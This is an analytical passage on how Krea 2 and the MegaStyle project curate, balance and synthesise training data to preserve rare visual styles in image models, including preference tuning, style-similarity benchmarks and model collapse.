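*MegaStyle* uses a method from the same earlier work to balance its written descriptions, and gives the rule. To select M items from clusters of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, the program looks for the cap n that minimises

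|M − Σ min(n, s_j)|

and takes at most n items from each cluster. In the example of the thousand dogs, suppose that the 900 photographs, 90 digital paintings and 10 woodcuts form three clusters and the target is 200 pictures. The best cap is 100, which keeps 100 photographs and every painting and woodcut. The share of woodcuts rises from 1% to 5%, but there are still only ten of them. Balancing can therefore widen a model's default, and it makes the model see each woodcut more often for a given amount of training, but it can't supply examples that nobody collected.

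The cap also works only if the clusters reflect style. If all the dogs land in one cluster, the cap doesn't protect the woodcuts. Krea's next step carries a similar risk. Within each of the smallest clusters, the team removed pictures that were too similar according to SigLIP, a model much like CLIP. In a test by *MegaStyle*, SigLIP's closest match for a picture had the right style only 10% of the time and often shared the picture's subject instead. An engraving and a watercolour of the same harbour might therefore count as near-duplicates. But the test used an older version of SigLIP than the one Krea names elsewhere in its pipeline, and Krea's threshold may be strict enough to avoid the problem.

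Lee and colleagues also searched for rare concepts. They ranked English Wikipedia articles by how other articles link to them, kept the top 90%, and removed subjects that can't be drawn. They then searched their captions for each of the roughly five million remaining subjects. They prioritized images whose captions contained rare concepts, and confirmed with a second search that no concept had disappeared completely.

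The search is well suited to people and places that users request by name, and it should also help with art movements that have their own articles. But it depends on captions, so a woodcut labelled "a dog" is counted only as a picture of a dog. Also, one surviving picture is enough to keep a concept from disappearing completely, but the 2022 models needed a few hundred pictures to imitate an artist recognisably.

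Lee and colleagues say midtraining is typically the last stage where they can give a model broad coverage of visual domains. If they are right, a style that is scarce in the midtraining data will probably remain weak unless a user adds an adapter.

### The hand-picked set and what follows it

In the next stage, the team fine-tuned separate copies of the model on small, hand-picked sets of highly aesthetic pictures, one set for each visual domain, and then merged the copies. They found that once a set was large enough, the quality of its pictures mattered far more than their number. The stage reduced the excessive colour saturation of earlier versions. It deliberately pushes the model towards a preferred look, so Krea 2 relies on its earlier stages for stylistic range.

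Preference tuning could then reduce that range. The method Krea started from, called DPO, shows the model a preferred picture A and a rejected picture B, and training increases

log(p_new(A) / p_old(A)) − log(p_new(B) / p_old(B))

where each p is the model's probability of drawing that picture. The difference can grow even if both pictures become less likely. If A becomes half as likely and B a tenth as likely, it rises from 0 to log 5. Lee and colleagues saw this happen with several mixtures of preference data. The model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, and its pictures developed fine-grained flaws. By the same arithmetic, a woodcut could win its comparison and still become rarer. The team changed the formula to reduce the drift but give no figures for how well this worked.

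A final round of tuning rewards images that are attractive, follow the prompt, and have legible text and correct structure. The reward for following the prompt splits each request into separate requirements and checks them one by one. If "woodcut" is one of those requirements, this should discourage style override, which a single score for general appeal does not do.

Krea has published one version of the model from before the later tuning, Krea 2 Raw, and one from after it, Krea 2 Turbo, so outsiders can compare them. If Raw drew a style that Turbo no longer drew from the same prompts, the later stages would have caused the loss. The comparison could not show that preference tuning was the cause, because Turbo has also gone through a process that speeds up drawing, and Krea advises against using Raw to make pictures.

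### A prompt expander with a house style

Krea 2 was trained mostly on long captions, but users tend to write short prompts, so a language model called the prompt expander turns "a dog" into a detailed description for the image model. To train the expander, Lee and colleagues had another language model shorten real captions into casual requests, then taught the expander to recover the originals. The expander's training data included extra artistic images and leaned slightly towards photography for requests that seemed to call for a photograph.

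Next they rewarded the expander for the quality of the resulting pictures and for staying faithful to the request. Expanders trained this way can settle on a single safe style that always scores well, so the team added a reward for differences among pictures made from the same prompt. When they tried phasing this reward out during training, variety quickly collapsed once its weight became too small, so they kept it to the end.

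This narrow default does not come from the image model's training data. An expander can also widen a default. Suppose that, without an expander, the image model draws one woodcut in 8,000 pictures of dogs, but succeeds 99% of the time when the prompt asks for one. If the expander adds "woodcut" to one request in 20, about 5% of users who type "a dog" will get a woodcut.

Lee and colleagues at Krea measured variety with DINOv3, an image-recognition network. Related networks respond to content as well as style, so a group of pictures could receive the reward for variety by showing different animal breeds in the same glossy style. The team doesn't report how much of the variety was in style.

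### How strong Krea's evidence is

Krea sells access to the model, and its report is mainly an account of what its staff did. Lee and colleagues include charts comparing attention layers and text encoders, but none comparing training sets. They say that Krea 2 is among the top ten text-to-image models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but a model can rank high overall and still draw some styles badly. A better reason to take the recipe seriously is that it fits much of what the controlled experiments suggest.

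A fair test would be expensive. Krea could train two small models on the same number of images, one on a random sample and the other on images selected with the clustering and rare-concept search, then prompt both for the same few hundred styles.

Krea has since released Krea 3, which it describes as an image-editing model built for production, so it is not a direct replacement for Krea 2. Krea 3 has its own technical report, which covers the model's design, training and data, according to Krea's product page *FLUX 3*. In the launch post of October 15, reprinted in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), the company says that the model keeps paintings, vector art and ink drawings in their own medium. Preserving a style that is already in the picture is easier than producing it from a word, so success at this would be weak evidence about the range of styles available from a text prompt.

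### How MegaStyle makes its pictures

Krea 2 can also copy the style of a reference picture. Lee and colleagues found that the subject of the reference often appeared in the result too, and that good training examples for this task were hard to get in large numbers. MegaStyle is an attempt to manufacture such examples.

The ideal training example is a pair of pictures in exactly the same style with different subjects. Matching pictures by artist is unreliable, because two Van Goghs from the same period can differ noticeably in colour and brushwork. Earlier projects made pairs with style-transfer programs, but according to *MegaStyle*, these mostly copied the basic colours, and the texture and brushwork varied from picture to picture.

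MegaStyle instead used separate text descriptions for style and content. It collected two million stylised images, including 80,000 from WikiArt, and had Qwen3-VL describe the style of each in 32 words. The model was told to give the overall style, then the colours, light, medium, texture and brushwork, without mentioning the subject. For another two million images, Qwen3-VL described only the objects and how they related to each other, leaving out colour. Removing duplicates and balancing the clusters left 170,000 style descriptions and 400,000 content descriptions.

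The styles and contents could make 68 billion combinations. MegaStyle paired each style with eight random contents and used Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model, to generate the images. A style that normally appears only with old harbours could therefore appear with a laptop or a bus. This random pairing directly addresses the entanglement of style and content, and is the approach supported by the coloured-shapes experiment.

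### How many styles there really are

The 170,000 descriptions fall under 8,355 overall styles, compared with 27 in WikiArt. They are spread fairly evenly. The most common style, graphic illustration, makes up only 1.18% of the descriptions, and the 30 most common make up about 24%. The other styles average about 15 descriptions, or roughly 125 pictures, each.

But 8,355 is the number of labels, and some of them may not be distinct styles. Nine of the top 30 contain the word "digital", including "digital rendering", "digital painting" and "3D digital illustration", and some of these might be hard to tell apart. "Contemporary interior design" is arguably a subject, and "chiaroscuro" is a way of handling light. The collection is certainly broader than WikiArt, but probably not 300 times broader, even though it has about 300 times as many labels as WikiArt's 27 categories.

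Its breadth is also limited by what Qwen3-VL can describe and what Qwen-Image can draw. *MegaStyle* acknowledges that Qwen3-VL has difficulty recognising uncommon styles and sometimes uses vague words for texture and brushwork. Qwen-Image also associates styles with particular subjects. When the description mentions "Japanese painting", it tends to draw people in kimonos with traditional hairstyles, often in front of old buildings. Random pairing cannot remove these associations, because Qwen-Image reintroduces them when it generates the image.

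### What the MegaStyle tests found

The team used the pictures to train a new measure of style, as an alternative to CSD. Training pulls a picture's vector z towards those of other pictures made from the same style description. For a picture i and a partner p, the main part of the loss is

−log( exp(z_i · z_p / 0.07) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / 0.07) )

with the sum running over all the other pictures a. The loss is small when the partner is much more similar to the picture than the rest are. In the tests, each measure had to find another picture in the same style, and these are the shares of first choices that were right:

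| Test pictures | CLIP | CSD | MegaStyle's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by Qwen-Image, 2,400 styles | 9.3% | 45.6% | 87.3% |
| Drawn by FLUX, 2,400 styles | 2.4% | 14.2% | 22.7% |
| Made by style-transfer programs, 950 styles | 1.7% | 60.9% | 78.9% |
| Real artworks, 40 styles | 40.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The first result makes the new measure look better than it is, because Qwen-Image also drew the pictures used to train the measure. On FLUX's pictures, which came from the same prompts, the new measure's accuracy fell by about three-quarters. CSD's accuracy fell by more than two-thirds even though it had no such advantage, so most of the drop probably occurred because FLUX draws the described styles less consistently. On real artworks, with one query per style, the new measure got 34 right and CSD got 28, an encouraging but small lead.

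The team also trained a style-transfer model by adding an adapter to FLUX.1-dev. Given a reference picture and a description of a new subject, the model draws that subject in the reference's style. More than 30 volunteers ranked its results against those of seven other methods on 20 tasks. It scored 31.4 for matching the style, compared with 18.2 for the next best method, and also led on matching the text. Part of that lead may come from FLUX. StyleShot, one of the other methods, did not originally use FLUX, so the team retrained it on FLUX for a fairer comparison.

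Two further experiments change only the training pictures. The scores are similarities to 50 real reference artworks, multiplied by 100:

| Method, built on FLUX | Training pictures | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| MegaStyle's | JourneyDB | 34.6 |
| MegaStyle's | OmniStyle-150K | 51.5 |
| MegaStyle's | MegaStyle | 76.2 |
| StyleShot | Its original collection | 57.1 |
| StyleShot | MegaStyle | 67.7 |

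This is the best evidence for the collection, because the collection improved two different methods. But the size of the gains is doubtful, because the similarity scores come from MegaStyle's own measure of style, which was trained on the same pictures. The volunteers compared finished methods, so their judgments don't isolate the effect of the collection.

The comparison also can't show whether AI-made pictures are a good substitute for human ones, because all three collections in the first experiment are AI-made. JourneyDB's pictures come from Midjourney, and style-transfer programs made OmniStyle-150K. JourneyDB has more style descriptions than MegaStyle (300,000) and three times as many pictures, yet it did worst. The paper attributes this to inconsistent style within JourneyDB's pairs. That explanation is plausible, and if it's correct, the consistency of the examples mattered more here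 than their number or variety.

Training may have used only about a third of MegaStyle's 1.4 million pictures. It ran for 30,000 steps with eight pairs at a time, which makes 480,000 pictures if eight is the total across all processors. The result doesn't show that training needs all 1.4 million.

### Whether AI-made images do harm

Lee and colleagues write that even a small proportion of AI-made images biases a model's output. They explain that such images are easier to learn, which in effect limits how good the model can become. They give no proportion or measurement, so the claim is a report of their experience training image models.

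Even a small share of AI-made images could plausibly affect what a model learns, especially about rare styles. Suppose a collection of a billion images includes a million AI-made ones, or 0.1%. Spread evenly across styles, they would hardly matter. But if one style has 300 genuine examples and 2,700 AI imitations, the model will learn that style mostly from the imitations. Aesthetic filters could increase the share of AI-made images, since LAION's predictor scores them too highly, according to the ERNIE Team. Krea's use of a separate classifier to remove them is a sensible precaution, but the classifier could also remove some smooth digital paintings by human artists, and Krea publishes no error rates for it.

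Krea's disagreement with MegaStyle is narrower than it first appears, because Krea's ban on AI-made pictures applies to pretraining. During preference tuning, Lee and colleagues automatically generate large numbers of picture pairs, most of which include at least one picture from the model itself. The last round of tuning also scores the model's own pictures. In these stages, an AI-made picture can serve as an example of what to avoid. The model card also lists "synthetic data generated through proprietary methods" among the training data, without specifying whether that means pictures, captions or both.

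*MegaStyle* teaches an existing text-to-image model to follow a reference picture, rather than training one from scratch, and tests the result on real artworks. Krea and *MegaStyle* could both be right, because AI-made images could be bad for teaching a model what pictures look like and still be good for teaching it to separate style from subject.

### When models train on their own output

The most serious worry about AI-made images is model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when each new model trains on pictures from the one before. (The loops that ended in lighthouses involved no retraining, so they are not an example.)

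The example of the thousand dogs shows how this could happen. If each model applies the squaring from that example, the first draws one woodcut in about 8,000 pictures, and a second model trained only on the first one's output draws one in 66 million. A small set of generated pictures may also contain no woodcuts by chance, and a model trained on it can't bring the style back.

The outcome is different if half of every new training set comes from the original collection of real pictures, because at least 0.5% of the set will then always be woodcuts. With the same squaring, the share of woodcuts in the output settles at about one in 36,000. The default output covers a narrower range of styles than it did, but each new model is still trained on woodcuts and can learn to draw them on request.

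With real models, the loss in each round depends on the model and its settings, not on a fixed rule such as squaring each share. Tests of ImageNet generators by Farnia and colleagues show that some variety can disappear even in the first round, but not how quickly the losses would add up.

Unlike such a loop, MegaStyle uses Qwen-Image's output only once, and the researchers decided in advance how many pictures each style would get. Qwen-Image's default style therefore can't crowd out the rarer ones, as it would if the team had asked for 1.4 million pictures and kept whatever came out. Park and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they added generated pictures to fill gaps in the data for Illustrious.

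*MegaStyle* curates its prompts but describes no check that each finished picture has the style named in its prompt. If Qwen-Image produces a smooth digital illustration when prompted for a woodcut, all eight pictures may share that look, and training will treat them as a consistent style. The style model can still learn from them, since its task is to copy the look of the reference, but the collection gains no woodcuts. A person could catch this by looking at a sample, but replacing the failures would take real woodcuts or a generator trained on some.
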